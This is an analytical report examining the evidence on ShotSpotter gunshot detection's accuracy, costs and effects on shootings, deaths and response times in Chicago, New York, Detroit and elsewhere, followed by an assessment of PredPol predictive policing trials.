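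### Chicago's outcome codes

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and in 4,556 cases the outcome code indicated a likely gun crime. The *confirmed-alert rate*, the share of alerts for which responders found evidence of the event, was therefore 10.9%. Including the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome lowers it to 9.1%.

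The inspector general's office raised the rate by counting every homicide as a gun crime, because it could not tell which ones involved guns. But it also kept alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, which lowered the rate because one shooting could add several alerts to the total but only one gun-crime report.

The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, had already published a similar count in support of a defendant challenging ShotSpotter evidence. Its *Research Findings* reports that 89% of deployments between July 2019 and April 2021 turned up no evidence of a gun-related crime, and 90.4% over the following year. The center's *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* adds that 86% of deployments in the first period turned up no crime at all. The first count and the inspector general's use the same city's dispatch records for overlapping months, so their agreement suggests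 the arithmetic is right but isn't a second measurement of ShotSpotter's accuracy.

The MacArthur Justice Center calls more than 40,000 of these deployments "unfounded". That goes too far, because an outcome code records only what officers found on their first visit. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021), another study that SoundThinking commissioned, found that only 49% of 911 calls reporting that someone had been shot ended with a gun-related code. Some callers were surely mistaken, but in other cases the victim may have left for hospital before police arrived. When officers found nothing after a ShotSpotter alert, they typically closed the case 12 minutes after being sent, so once they had driven there, they had little time to find a shell casing in the dark.

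Edgeworth's comparison has a weakness too. Ordinary reports of gunfire make up more than 90% of the relevant 911 calls and are much more like ShotSpotter alerts than reports of a wounded person are. Edgeworth had the data to calculate how often those calls led to a gun-related code, but its report doesn't include that rate. If it was also about 10%, we could infer little about ShotSpotter in particular from Chicago's low rate of confirmed alerts. If it was much higher, the difference would be evidence against the sensors.

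SoundThinking also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. That argument is circular if the question is whether alerts are accurate. The recording could help answer that question, but only if someone other than the company's reviewer assessed it.

### New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts

New York's police department (NYPD) sorts alerts into three groups. An alert is confirmed if officers find evidence such as a gun, casings, video, a victim or an eyewitness, or if someone called 911 about a shooting. It is unfounded if officers decide the sound was something else, such as firecrackers, and unconfirmed otherwise. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023, of which they confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded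 and left 771 unconfirmed.

Of 940 ShotSpotter alerts, 122 were confirmed as gunfire, 47 were unfounded, and 771 were unconfirmed. The alerts were right 13% of the time if none of the unconfirmed ones were gunfire, and 95% of the time (893 out of 940) if all of them were.

| Share of unconfirmed alerts that were gunfire | Total alerts that were gunfire | Share of all 940 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 13% |
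| 20% | 276 | 29% |
| 50% | 508 | 54% |
| 80% | 739 | 79% |
| All | 893 | 95% |

The 771 alerts that officers couldn't settle probably include both gunfire and other noises, since revolvers keep their casings and some bangs leave no trace. Excluding those alerts doesn't give a reliable accuracy rate either. Officers confirmed gunfire in 72% of the 169 alerts they could settle, but the other 771 may have been quite different. Even the settled cases can be wrong, because a casing may come from an earlier shooting and a 911 caller may have heard the same firework as the sensors.

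The police department objected that detectives may confirm a shooting later. That is a fair point, but the department didn't track later confirmations, so nobody could say how often they happened. The comptroller's auditors recommended that it start counting them.

In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, argues that a lack of evidence at the scene doesn't prove that no shooting took place, since shooters may pick up their casings or fire from cars, and witnesses may refuse to talk (SoundThinking, 2024). He is right, so 13% can't be used as a measure of accuracy. But the company's 97% figure treats every alert without a complaint as correct, even when no evidence confirms a shooting.

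The auditors took their categories from the police department's tracking report, so Clark's further accusation that they used their own metric and ignored the department's is wrong. Later in his letter, he criticises "the standard that NYPD uses to confirm a ShotSpotter alert".

The letter's most useful evidence is a set of recordings from unconfirmed alerts, which Clark says even an untrained listener can recognise as gunfire. If so, the police missed some real shootings. But the company chose the recordings, so they can't show what share of the 771 alerts were real gunfire.

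Outside experts could estimate the share of alerts caused by gunfire by listening to a random sample of the recordings. Suppose they listened to 100 of the 771 recordings and judged 60 to be gunfire. The estimate for all 940 alerts would then be 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The experts might confuse fireworks with guns too, so the test should include recordings of known gunfire and known fireworks, without telling the experts which are which.

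### A contract that penalised only missed gunfire

SoundThinking tells both cities that its contracts hold it to 90% accuracy, with financial penalties if it falls short. In New York, the contract measured performance as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed incidents + false negatives)

Every alert counted as a success, including the 47 that officers judged unfounded in June 2023. The company lost money if it missed too much gunfire, but not if it sent police to investigate fireworks.

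False alerts could even raise the score under this formula, so the score can't support a claim about false positives. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed five more, for a score of 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, its score would have been 270 out of 300, or 90%. There is no evidence that the company did this, and the extra alerts might have annoyed its customer.

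The standard exposed a weakness in Manhattan, where ShotSpotter fell below 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings, especially in Harlem. Starting in 2022, it had to credit the city with two weeks' fees for any borough where it missed the target in at least two months of a quarter. For Manhattan, that was about $23,000. The New York City Comptroller verified credits for two quarters of 2022. From January to June 2023, ShotSpotter scored above 90% in every borough.

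The count of missed gunfire was probably too low, because police could count a missed shooting only if they learned of it another way, usually from a 911 call or a patrol. SoundThinking itself says that 75–80% of gunfire in New York is never reported to 911. In Manhattan in 2022, ShotSpotter sent 1,518 alerts and police reported 213 missed or wrongly dismissed shootings, for a score of 88%. If police learned of only a quarter of the gunfire that produced no alert, the true number of misses would be 852 and the score would fall to 64%, even if every alert was for real gunfire.

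That calculation depends on the estimate of unreported gunfire, and such estimates can be circular. Edgeworth claims that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, citing a Brookings study that used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire. Few people call 911 about a shooting that never happened, so any false alerts in the data would make gunfire look more underreported than it is.

Reporters have also checked for shootings that the sensors missed. Type Investigations (2024), working with the newspaper South Side Weekly, found that ShotSpotter had routinely failed to detect shootings inside its Chicago coverage area. According to Max, San Antonio police identified five shooting victims in areas where the sensors had not detected the shots. Records of shooting victims are a good check for missed gunfire because hospitals and police usually learn of victims without the sensors. But these records don't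 show how many shots the system misses when no one is hurt, or how many of its alerts are false.

### What live-fire tests can settle

In a live-fire test, police fire guns at known times and places, so the source of each sound is known. Calhoun and colleagues describe a test that Pittsburgh police ran in December 2018, before ShotSpotter went into use there. Officers fired 324 shots from three handguns at nine positions, in 162 firings that were either single shots or bursts of three. ShotSpotter detected all 162 firings and located 96.9% of them to within 25 metres.

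These results are good evidence that the system can detect and locate shots from ordinary handguns in favourable conditions. Pittsburgh had unusually many sensors for its area, there was little wind, and most nearby buildings were houses of one to three storeys. Manhattan, where ShotSpotter struggled, is very different. The 162 firings are also less informative than firings from 162 separate places would be, because they came from only nine positions, with 18 from each. If detection depends mainly on location, success at all nine positions is still compatible with failure at more than a quarter of locations.

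Location errors in real cases can be much larger than the Pittsburgh test suggests. In a murder case in Rochester, New York, ShotSpotter placed the gunfire a mile and a half from where it happened, according to Max. One case doesn't show how common large errors are, and the Pittsburgh test is too small to rule out rare ones.

The Pittsburgh test included no fireworks, nail guns or backfiring cars, so it provides no evidence about false alerts. Max found two older live-fire tests of ShotSpotter, from 1997 and 2006, but neither measured false alerts. Both took place before 2011, when the company's own reviewers replaced local police in checking the sounds.

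A test with fireworks would help, but the share of alerts that are real also depends on how many gunshots and fireworks there are. Suppose a system alerts police to 95% of gunshots and 5% of fireworks. In a month with 100 gunshots and 1,000 fireworks, it sends 95 real alerts and 50 false ones, so 66% are real. With 10,000 fireworks and the same number of gunshots, it sends 500 false alerts, and only 16% of all alerts are real. Differences in the number of gunshots and fireworks may be one reason why the share of alerts that police confirm varies so much between cities. Charlotte's police found evidence of gunfire after only one in 41 alerts, compared with about one in five in San Antonio, although differences in how thoroughly officers search could also explain the gap.

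The US Justice Department and an outside research centre ran tests of a rival system called SECURES in two Virginia cities, so the developer did not control the results. The tests used both guns and fireworks and measured missed gunfire and false alerts separately. The investigators refused to calculate accuracy from police reports because officers often can't tell what made a sound. The reports still helped identify problems, and indicated that the system was "essentially useless" to police around New Year's Eve and in early July. The investigators advised police departments to test such a system in every area where they plan to use it.

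## Whether gunshot detection reduces shootings or saves lives

Gunshot sensors can't prevent the gunfire that triggers an alert, but they could reduce harm by helping police catch more shooters or reach wounded people sooner. Researchers studying more than a dozen American cities have often found that police collect more evidence with the sensors, but most have found no detectable change in shootings. Researchers have not yet settled whether the sensors save lives.

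### From fewer shootings to faster help

The Chicago Justice Project, a critic of ShotSpotter, says in *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) that the original sales pitch was that alerts would lead to more arrests and convictions, and therefore to less gun violence. Chicago's police department once credited ShotSpotter with a fall in shootings. The University of Virginia reported that the economist Jennifer Doleac, when asked about the department's claim, said there was very good evidence that the system detects gunfire but questioned whether it saves lives, solves cases or reduces crime.

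The company's current promises are narrower. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a one-page brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School that urges Detroit to drop the system, quotes SoundThinking's website as promising that police will respond to a larger share of gunfire, arrive sooner to help victims and find witnesses, and locate more evidence. None of these is a promise of fewer shootings. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* describes the core purpose as detecting gunfire that nobody reports and getting help there faster.

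A study that finds no fall in shootings therefore counts against the old promise but not necessarily the new one. Residents may still expect less gun crime, as the researcher Daniel Lawrence points out in Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). Police chiefs also still make the old promise. Detroit's chief, Todd Bettison, called ShotSpotter integral to his city's historic drop in homicides, according to BridgeDetroit's *DPD chief defends ShotSpotter use* (2026). He added that its alerts had potentially saved 114 shooting victims in a year, but that count doesn't show how many would have survived without an alert.

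### Kansas City's streets and their statistical twins

*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the largest evaluation so far, which covers Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago. The US Justice Department's research institute paid for the evaluation with a grant of about $503,000.

Kansas City's sensors have covered the same 3.5 square miles since October 2012. The researchers divided the city into street segments, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. ShotSpotter covered 1,597 segments, which left more than 32,000 for comparison. The researchers weighted the uncovered segments to form a synthetic control that matched the covered area on earlier shootings, arrests, poverty and other characteristics. For example, the covered area and the synthetic control each had 84 fatal shootings before installation.

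The table gives the results through 2019. The confidence intervals come from repeating the calculation 250 times with randomly reassigned streets.

| Outcome | Covered area | Weighted comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | 476 | 365 | 30.4% higher | 7.4% to 59.1% higher |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 | 11.2% higher | 0.3% lower to 24.3% higher |
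| Calls reporting gunfire | 5,665 | 7,286 | 22.2% lower | 29.2% to 14.1% lower |
| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 | 1.2% lower | 25.5% lower to 31.1% higher |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389 | 395 | 1.4% lower | 24.2% lower to 15.0% higher |
| Gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 | 0.9% lower | 10.2% lower to 8.0% higher |

The increase in ballistic evidence supports one of SoundThinking's current promises, and the increase in recovered guns is consistent with it. But evidence collection also rose by 29.7% in the streets just outside the covered area. Piza and colleagues interpret this as the benefit spreading beyond that area. Police in that part of the city may instead have begun collecting more casings for some other reason, in which case the sensors' effect was smaller than the table shows.

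The researchers found no detectable improvement in *clearance rates*, the share of cases that police solve, for either fatal or non-fatal shootings, even though extra evidence should help detectives solve cases. They also found no increase in evidence from shootings with victims, so most of the additional casings probably came from gunfire that hit nobody.

The fall in calls about gunfire may not mean that people fired fewer shots. If they had, we would expect fewer victims as well, and the rows below don't show that. Residents may instead have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors had already alerted the police.

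The null result for deaths is not very informative because the interval includes a reduction of a quarter. The interval for gun assaults and robberies is much narrower and seems to rule out a large reduction. But the report's matching table lists 1,091 of these crimes in the covered area before installation and 460 in the comparison area. Unless one of those numbers is a misprint, the matching failed for this outcome.

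### Two analyses of Chicago

Chicago is harder to study because its sensors eventually covered the districts where about 80% of its fatal shootings took place, leaving few similarly violent areas without sensors. The same research team analysed the city twice and got different results.

In the federal report, Piza and colleagues compared street segments separately for each of ten installation phases. On average, covered areas had 15.6 more fatal shootings and 77.5 more non-fatal ones than their comparison areas. The journal article *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared whole police districts month by month, and its comparison group included districts still waiting for sensors. It found no significant effect on either kind of shooting.

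The sensors probably didn't cause the additional shootings in the first analysis. Connealy and colleagues think higher-risk districts may have received sensors first, and violence there could have been following a different trend. The disagreement shows how much the estimate depends on choices analysts make after the fact. The results for gun recoveries also differed. Recoveries rose by about 11% in the district analysis, while the street analysis found an increase in three phases, a decrease in one and no detectable change in six.

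The journal article concludes that the technology "had no effect" on shootings, a stronger claim than its numbers support. Its interval for fatal shootings runs from 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more per district. These appear to be monthly figures, since the data are monthly counts. If so, the results are compatible with a change ranging from a quarter fewer deaths to over 80% more, because the covered districts averaged about three fatal shootings a month. The article's percentages don't clarify the size of the effect, because they imply that fatal shootings outnumbered non-fatal ones, while its totals show almost nine non-fatal shootings for every fatal one.

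Of the studies that Connealy and colleagues review, one found that violent gun crime fell by about 24% in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and another found that gun assaults fell by 46% in Cincinnati. Most of the rest found no reduction in crimes with confirmed victims. All of these studies are quasi-experiments, so a local change that coincided with installation could have caused an apparent reduction or hidden a real one.

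The study closest to a randomised controlled trial took place in Philadelphia, where researchers assigned gunshot sensors to 17 surveillance-camera sites and kept another 17 as a comparison, partly at random. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire near the sensors rose by 259%, but the number of confirmed shootings did not change significantly. The trial showed that a city can randomise where it places gunshot sensors, but it tested a different company's equipment and, with 34 sites, could detect only a large effect on crime.

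### Delays for other callers

Every alert sends officers to a scene, and they can't answer other calls while they search for casings. Topper and Ferrazares measured this effect in Chicago using the staggered rollout of sensors across districts, as Ferrazares did for body-worn cameras.

In a 2024 draft of their paper, which the Journal of Human Resources published in July 2026, Topper and Ferrazares found that dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to 911 calls once a district had ShotSpotter. Officers arrived 13% later, which would add 78 seconds to a ten-minute response, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. The economists advise departments to check whether they have enough officers before adopting such a system.

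The study's design can't rule out every local coincidence, but the alerts could plausibly have caused the delay, given how many Chicago's police received. The delay also affects people whom studies of gunshot victims leave out, such as those calling about a stabbing or a violent partner.

### Smaller tests in Durham and Detroit

Durham, North Carolina, piloted ShotSpotter for 12 months in three square miles with historically high levels of gun violence. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024), from Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice, found that the system more than doubled the number of gunfire notifications and that the median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about the system's effect on gun violence, which is unsurprising after one year in such a small area.

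The most useful data from Durham cover the 52 incidents in which someone was shot. ShotSpotter sent an alert for 26 of them, and people called 911 about 50, so police learned of at most two only because of the sensors. In the others, an alert could help victims only by arriving before the call or by giving a better location. Saving a minute or two might matter a great deal to someone bleeding heavily, but there were few such people in Durham.

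Two groups have studied Detroit, which switched on its first sensors in March 2021. Davis and colleagues (2026), in *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, compared the first neighbourhoods to receive sensors with those that got them in October 2022. Violent crime fell by 6.5% relative to the comparison areas and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%, but neither change was significant at the usual 5% level. Davis and colleagues still conclude that the technology "reduces violent crime in Detroit", though the same reasoning would imply that it increases nonviolent crime.

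Davis and colleagues also found 322% more gunshot-related calls for service, but no detectable change in clearance rates or police travel time. The travel-time result is consistent with the delays in Chicago, because travel time excludes the wait for a car to become free, which is most of a caller's wait when officers are busy.

The second group used a public-records request to get Detroit police data on the outcomes of 5,853 early alerts. Two alerts led to an arrest and 798 to the recovery of a gun, two of the group's members wrote in The Conversation (2026). The group also found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by 47% where the sensors were installed, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. Residents may have called less at first because they trusted the sensors. Tian An Wong, who co-wrote the article, cautions against judging the system by its arrests, since an arrest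 doesn't necessarily reduce gun violence.

In the Detroit Free Press' *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (2026), police chief Bettison replies that the research on his city predates the system's full expansion. He is right, since both studies end in late 2022. His own evidence is a 56% fall in shootings on the city's east side and a drop in response time from 8 minutes 8 seconds to 6 minutes 49 seconds. Neither figure has a comparison group, and homicides were falling across the country. He has also given two different totals for arrests in 2025, 78 and 256.

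Bettison also writes that 24.5% of Detroit's alerts in 2025 had no matching 911 call. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* puts the share of gunfire that nobody reports at about 90%. If that share is right and the alerts are a fair sample of gunfire, about 90% of alerts should have had no matching call. Detroit may be matching calls to alerts too loosely. If it isn't, the sensors there add far less to what residents report than the company suggests.

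### An estimate of 49 lives a year

An October 2026 shooting in Chicago shows how gunshot sensors might save lives. A 19-year-old shot in the head and a 15-year-old shot in the stomach lay in a crashed car for eight minutes before police dispatched anyone, according to *2 critically injured shooting victims wait 8 minutes* (Hecke, 2026). ShotSpotter had once covered the block. An alert within a minute could have brought officers sooner, and Chicago's officers carry tourniquets and know how to use them.

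In Camden, New Jersey, researchers examined 627 shootings and found that police and ambulances arrived faster after an alert than after a 911 call. Police drove the victim to hospital themselves in 36% of the cases that began with an alert, compared with 4% of the others. Mortality did not differ significantly between the two groups. In Chicago, Piza and colleagues tracked patrol cars over the last 500 metres to a scene. Officers covered that distance about ten seconds faster after alerts for non-fatal shootings and three seconds slower for fatal ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. This measurement leaves out the main potential benefit of alerts, which is that officers set off sooner.

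In November 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research released *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, a working paper by six researchers at the University of Chicago, Duke and Clemson. They studied more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024, as Hecke (2026) reports in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*. They compared victims on either side of borders between police districts with and without ShotSpotter sensors. Victims on the side with sensors were less likely to die, a difference of about 49 deaths a year.

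The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers calculate that proving or disproving the effect by standard methods would take about 87 years of Chicago data, because halving the uncertainty takes four times as many years of data. The city can't wait that long to decide, and the researchers argue that it should weigh the likely benefits against the cost instead.

Chicago paid about $9 million a year for ShotSpotter. The federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The contract therefore breaks even if it prevents about two deaths every three years (9 ÷ 13.6 = 0.66 a year). If it prevents 49 a year, the benefit is worth about $666 million. The researchers estimated a 70% to 99.6% chance that benefits exceeded costs. They reached the higher figure by assuming that ShotSpotter did not cause more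 shootings.

### Testing the comparison and the arithmetic

Chicago installed its sensors by whole districts, so neighboring covered and uncovered districts also had different commanders and patrol forces. Because the data begin before the first sensors, researchers can check whether victims on the future ShotSpotter side were already less likely to die. If they were, something other than the sensors explains at least part of the gap.

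Sensors could also lower the recorded death rate without saving anyone, by leading police to lightly wounded people who would never have sought help. Suppose 600 people are shot and 100 die, a rate of 16.7%. If alerts uncover another 40 people with minor wounds, the rate falls to 15.6%, and an analyst would credit the system with saving about seven lives. This bias favours the technology, but it is probably small because most people with bullet wounds go to hospital and hospitals tell the police.

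Saving 49 lives a year would also be a surprisingly large effect. The area that ShotSpotter eventually covered had about 440 fatal shootings a year in 2017–2019, so the system would have to prevent roughly one death in ten. If alerts accompany only half of shootings with victims, as in Durham, they would have to prevent about one death in five in the shootings they accompany. Breaking even would require preventing fewer than one death in 600, which is much easier to believe.

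The 99.6% figure deserves the most suspicion. If the data alone made a benefit 99.6% likely, the result would have been statistically significant. A simple model reproduces both ends of the range. If the estimate of 49 has a standard error of 92 deaths a year, and every effect was equally plausible before the study, the chance that the true effect exceeds 0.66 is 70%. Ruling out harmful effects in advance raises that chance to 99.6%, because hardly any of the remaining probability lies between zero and 0.66. If the paper's calculation resembles this one, nearly all the apparent certainty at the top of the range comes from assuming that the system can't do harm.

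That model also shows how little the data add for anyone who doubts very large effects. Suppose a city official expects the system to prevent *m* deaths a year and thinks the truth probably lies within 20 deaths of that, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10. Combining this belief with the study gives a new expectation of

*m* + (49 − *m*) × 10² ÷ (10² + 92²)

An official who initially expects the system to save no lives ends up estimating that it saves 0.57 lives a year, worth $7.8 million, and narrowly rejects the contract. One who initially expects it to save five lives a year ends up at 5.5, worth $75 million, and signs. Fourteen years of data change each estimate by only about half a life a year, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the official believed beforehand.

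There is reason to start by expecting alerts to save some gunshot victims, because getting help to a bleeding person sooner should do some good and nobody has proposed an equally direct way for an alert to kill a gunshot victim. The more serious harm would be to other people. The border comparison counts only deaths among people who were shot, so it can't detect a death that followed a delayed response to another emergency. If the delays that Topper and Ferrazares found led to even one additional death a year, that would offset saving one gunshot victim a year.

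The money itself matters less. If each of the 34,000 alerts in 2020 occupied two officers for half an hour, at $100 an hour each, the annual cost would rise by $3.4 million and the break-even point would rise from 0.66 deaths to 0.91. Even if ShotSpotter passes a cost-benefit test, more ambulances or a violence-prevention programme might be a better use of the $9 million.

### Buying on weak evidence

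The working paper's central point is sound, because the usual 5% threshold does not account for the consequences of a mistake. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) develops a general version of this approach, calculating how much a policy can cost, relative to the event it is meant to prevent, before adopting it becomes the worse choice. VerBruggen (2025), reviewing the research in the Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, similarly observes that the wide margins of error include small benefits that would justify the price. In Kansas City, where coverage costs at most $315,000 a year, preventing one death in 40 years would be enough to justify it.

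As a general rule for buying police technology, however, this is too easy to satisfy. When the break-even point is close to zero, any favourable estimate will pass unless the buyer also considers how plausible it is. Chance alone gives a useless product a favourable estimate about half the time, and small, noisy studies tend to exaggerate the lives saved by more because their errors are larger. A vendor could therefore pass by commissioning several weak studies and publicising the most favourable one.

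A city can avoid this by starting from a modest expectation, counting harms to everyone affected and asking what another study would cost. If a trial could measure the system's effects for a few million dollars, running the trial may be better than cancelling the system or renewing it indefinitely.

In September 2024, *Researchers* (2024), an opinion article from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, presented earlier data on fatality rates and asked whether the data changed the debate. Days later, the Star Tribune's editors (2024) were less cautious. They wrote that there was "no question" Chicago needed ShotSpotter and that removing it would lead to deaths.

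### Before and after Chicago's cancellation

Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised in his campaign to end the contract. Piza showed his team's findings to the administration a couple of weeks before Johnson announced the cancellation in February 2024, and says he can't tell how much the findings influenced the decision. He argues in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the research supports the cancellation. The sensors were switched off on September 22, 2024.

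*Chicago After Shotspotter*, an interactive map released by the UChicago Justice Project in May 2026, reported that after police beats lost their sensors, responses there to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster on average. Violent crime fell by 11.3% and homicides by 32.1%. The project took its data from public-records requests and the city's data portal, so the seller had no control over the analysis.

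The design is still the weakest kind. Homicides were falling nationally, and the map's figures show almost identical declines in Chicago's crime hotspots. Violence clearly didn't surge after the cancellation, but it might have fallen further with the sensors on. The faster responses fit what Topper and Ferrazares found, but the 4.2-minute gain could also come from new staffing or a change in how dispatchers record calls. About 40% of Chicago never had sensors, and the project could have used those areas as a comparison group.

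SoundThinking objects that the project published no explanation of its methods, ignored seasonal variation and gave figures that the company could not reproduce. It also says the map doesn't measure how quickly help reaches unreported gunfire. The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026) similarly objects that the study did not look at gunshots. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* criticised the mayor's use of the map. These objections are largely correct, but they apply equally to Bettison's before-and-after figures for Detroit, which SoundThinking reproduces on its website.

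### A pilot that could settle something

Chicago has since asked nine companies, including SoundThinking, to propose a citywide system, according to Hecke's (2026) *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*. In November 2025, a city official said her team had reviewed the proposals and made a recommendation. In November 2026, the city still had no system. It revised its plan for a pilot that month, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. The council's 30-day deadline for a contract or an explanation is December 18, 2026.

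The referendum before the deadline was non-binding, and its question did not mention cost or false alerts. A separate poll also found support for gunshot detection, but most respondents worried about unjustified arrests and wasted police time (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). A well-designed pilot could directly address the worry about wasted police time.

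The study could not establish whether the technology reduces deaths. Suppose the pilot area has 600 shooting victims in a year, half of them in places with live alerts, and one victim in six normally dies. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate only if the rate dropped from about 17% to 8%. Even the most optimistic reading of the Chicago data doesn't suggest an effect of that size.

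The time between a shot and an officer's arrival is a proxy outcome, but the pilot could measure it well. If arrival times have a standard deviation of six minutes, the pilot could detect a difference of about 1.4 minutes with the same 600 cases, which is close to the gain in Durham. Medical data on survival and time to treatment could then give a rough estimate of how many lives arriving that much sooner might save.

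The city could make the comparison fair by installing sensors throughout the pilot area and drawing lots to decide when each beat starts receiving alerts. Until then, the beat's sensors would record gunfire without alerting anyone. Researchers would know when each detected shot was fired, even where police relied on 911 calls, so they could measure arrival times from the shot in every beat. Some residents will object to recording gunfire without alerting anyone, but the city has no alerts now, and every beat would get them by the end. Beats should be large enough, or far enough apart, that officers answering alerts in one don't delay responses in another.

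The pilot should also record how long people with other emergencies wait, because longer waits could cancel the benefit. Researchers could use hospital records to find victims whose shootings the sensors missed, and independent listeners could review a random sample of alerts. The contract has to give the researchers access to the recordings. Divya Ramjee, who worked on the second Detroit study, says that vendors' contracts generally restrict how cities can store, analyse or release such data.

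Finally, the city should publish its decision rule before the first alert. It might agree to buy the system if officers reach victims at least a minute sooner and other urgent calls wait no more than 15 seconds longer. The council should choose the exact thresholds, and the pilot must be large enough to test them.

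## Predictive policing software and crime

To reduce crime, predictive policing software has to choose better places to patrol than the police would have chosen, and the patrols have to prevent crimes there. PredPol's founders have reasonable evidence that the software, the best-known product of its kind, chose better places than human analysts did. The evidence that it prevented crime is much weaker, although the company's chief executive advertised double-digit reductions.

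### From crime reports to squares on a map

PredPol's founders adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to have a similar effect, perhaps because burglars return to streets where they have succeeded. Statisticians call this kind of model a *self-exciting point process*, because each event raises the chance of more.

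The software divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a block. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where the sum runs over every earlier crime in the square and *tᵢ* is when each one happened. The background rate, μₙ, reflects how much crime the square usually has. Each recent crime then adds a temporary increase. On average, one crime sets off θ more, and ω determines how quickly the increase fades.

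Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. Immediately after a burglary, the expected rate doubles to 0.04. Half of the increase is gone after a week, and almost all of it is gone after a month.

Nobody can observe which crimes set off others, so the software estimates this. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime was set off by an earlier one. It then uses those probabilities to revise μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. In the trials described below, the software did this at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous 365 days of crime reports, and marked the 20 squares with the highest estimated rates for each shift.

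### PredPol against human analysts

Mohler and his colleagues first compared the software's accuracy with that of crime analysts in two divisions of Kent Police, in England, and in the Southwest division of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The analysts and the software each marked 20 map squares per 12-hour shift. The researchers scored only predictions that officers had not received, so patrols could not prevent the predicted crimes. The table shows the percentage of target crimes, such as burglary and car theft, that happened inside the marked squares.

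| Division | Random squares | Map of the past week's crimes | Analyst | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did. It also saved work, since the analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the maps. But most of the squares it marked had no crime. In Southwest, it marked 4,680 squares over 117 days, and 46 crimes happened in them, so at most 1% of the marked squares had a crime.

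Mohler and colleagues tested maps based on three and seven days of crime, but not a simple map of each square's crimes over the past year, which a police department could make with a spreadsheet. That omission matters because much of the software's advantage may have come from using a whole year of crime data, while the analyst focused on the past week's. In Southwest, an average of 97% of the software's squares appeared again the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The researchers cite earlier studies in which similar models beat ordinary hotspot maps on historical data, but the trial doesn't show how much the aftershock part of the formula contributed.

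### Where the 7.4% reduction comes from

The researchers also ran a randomised trial of the software's effect on crime in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the analyst and the software produced a map each, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers used the software's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261.

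Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's predictions led to an average 7.4% reduction in crime. This figure compares crime at the average level of patrol with an estimate of crime without patrols in the marked squares, not with crime on days when officers used the analyst's map. To make the estimate, the researchers looked only at the software's days and compared each day's crime with the number of minutes officers had spent in the marked squares. They found about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol and used this relationship to calculate how much crime there would have been with no patrols there.

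Officers visited the squares when they had no calls to answer, so patrol time was not randomly assigned. A day with many crimes would have left them less time to patrol, so crime would be lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols deterred nobody. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the three divisions, so any general fall in crime over the same months would have strengthened the correlation between more patrol and less crime.

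On the analyst's days, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the fact that only one map's result was significant doesn't establish that the maps differ. The two estimates differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, with a standard error of about 0.67, so chance could easily explain the difference.

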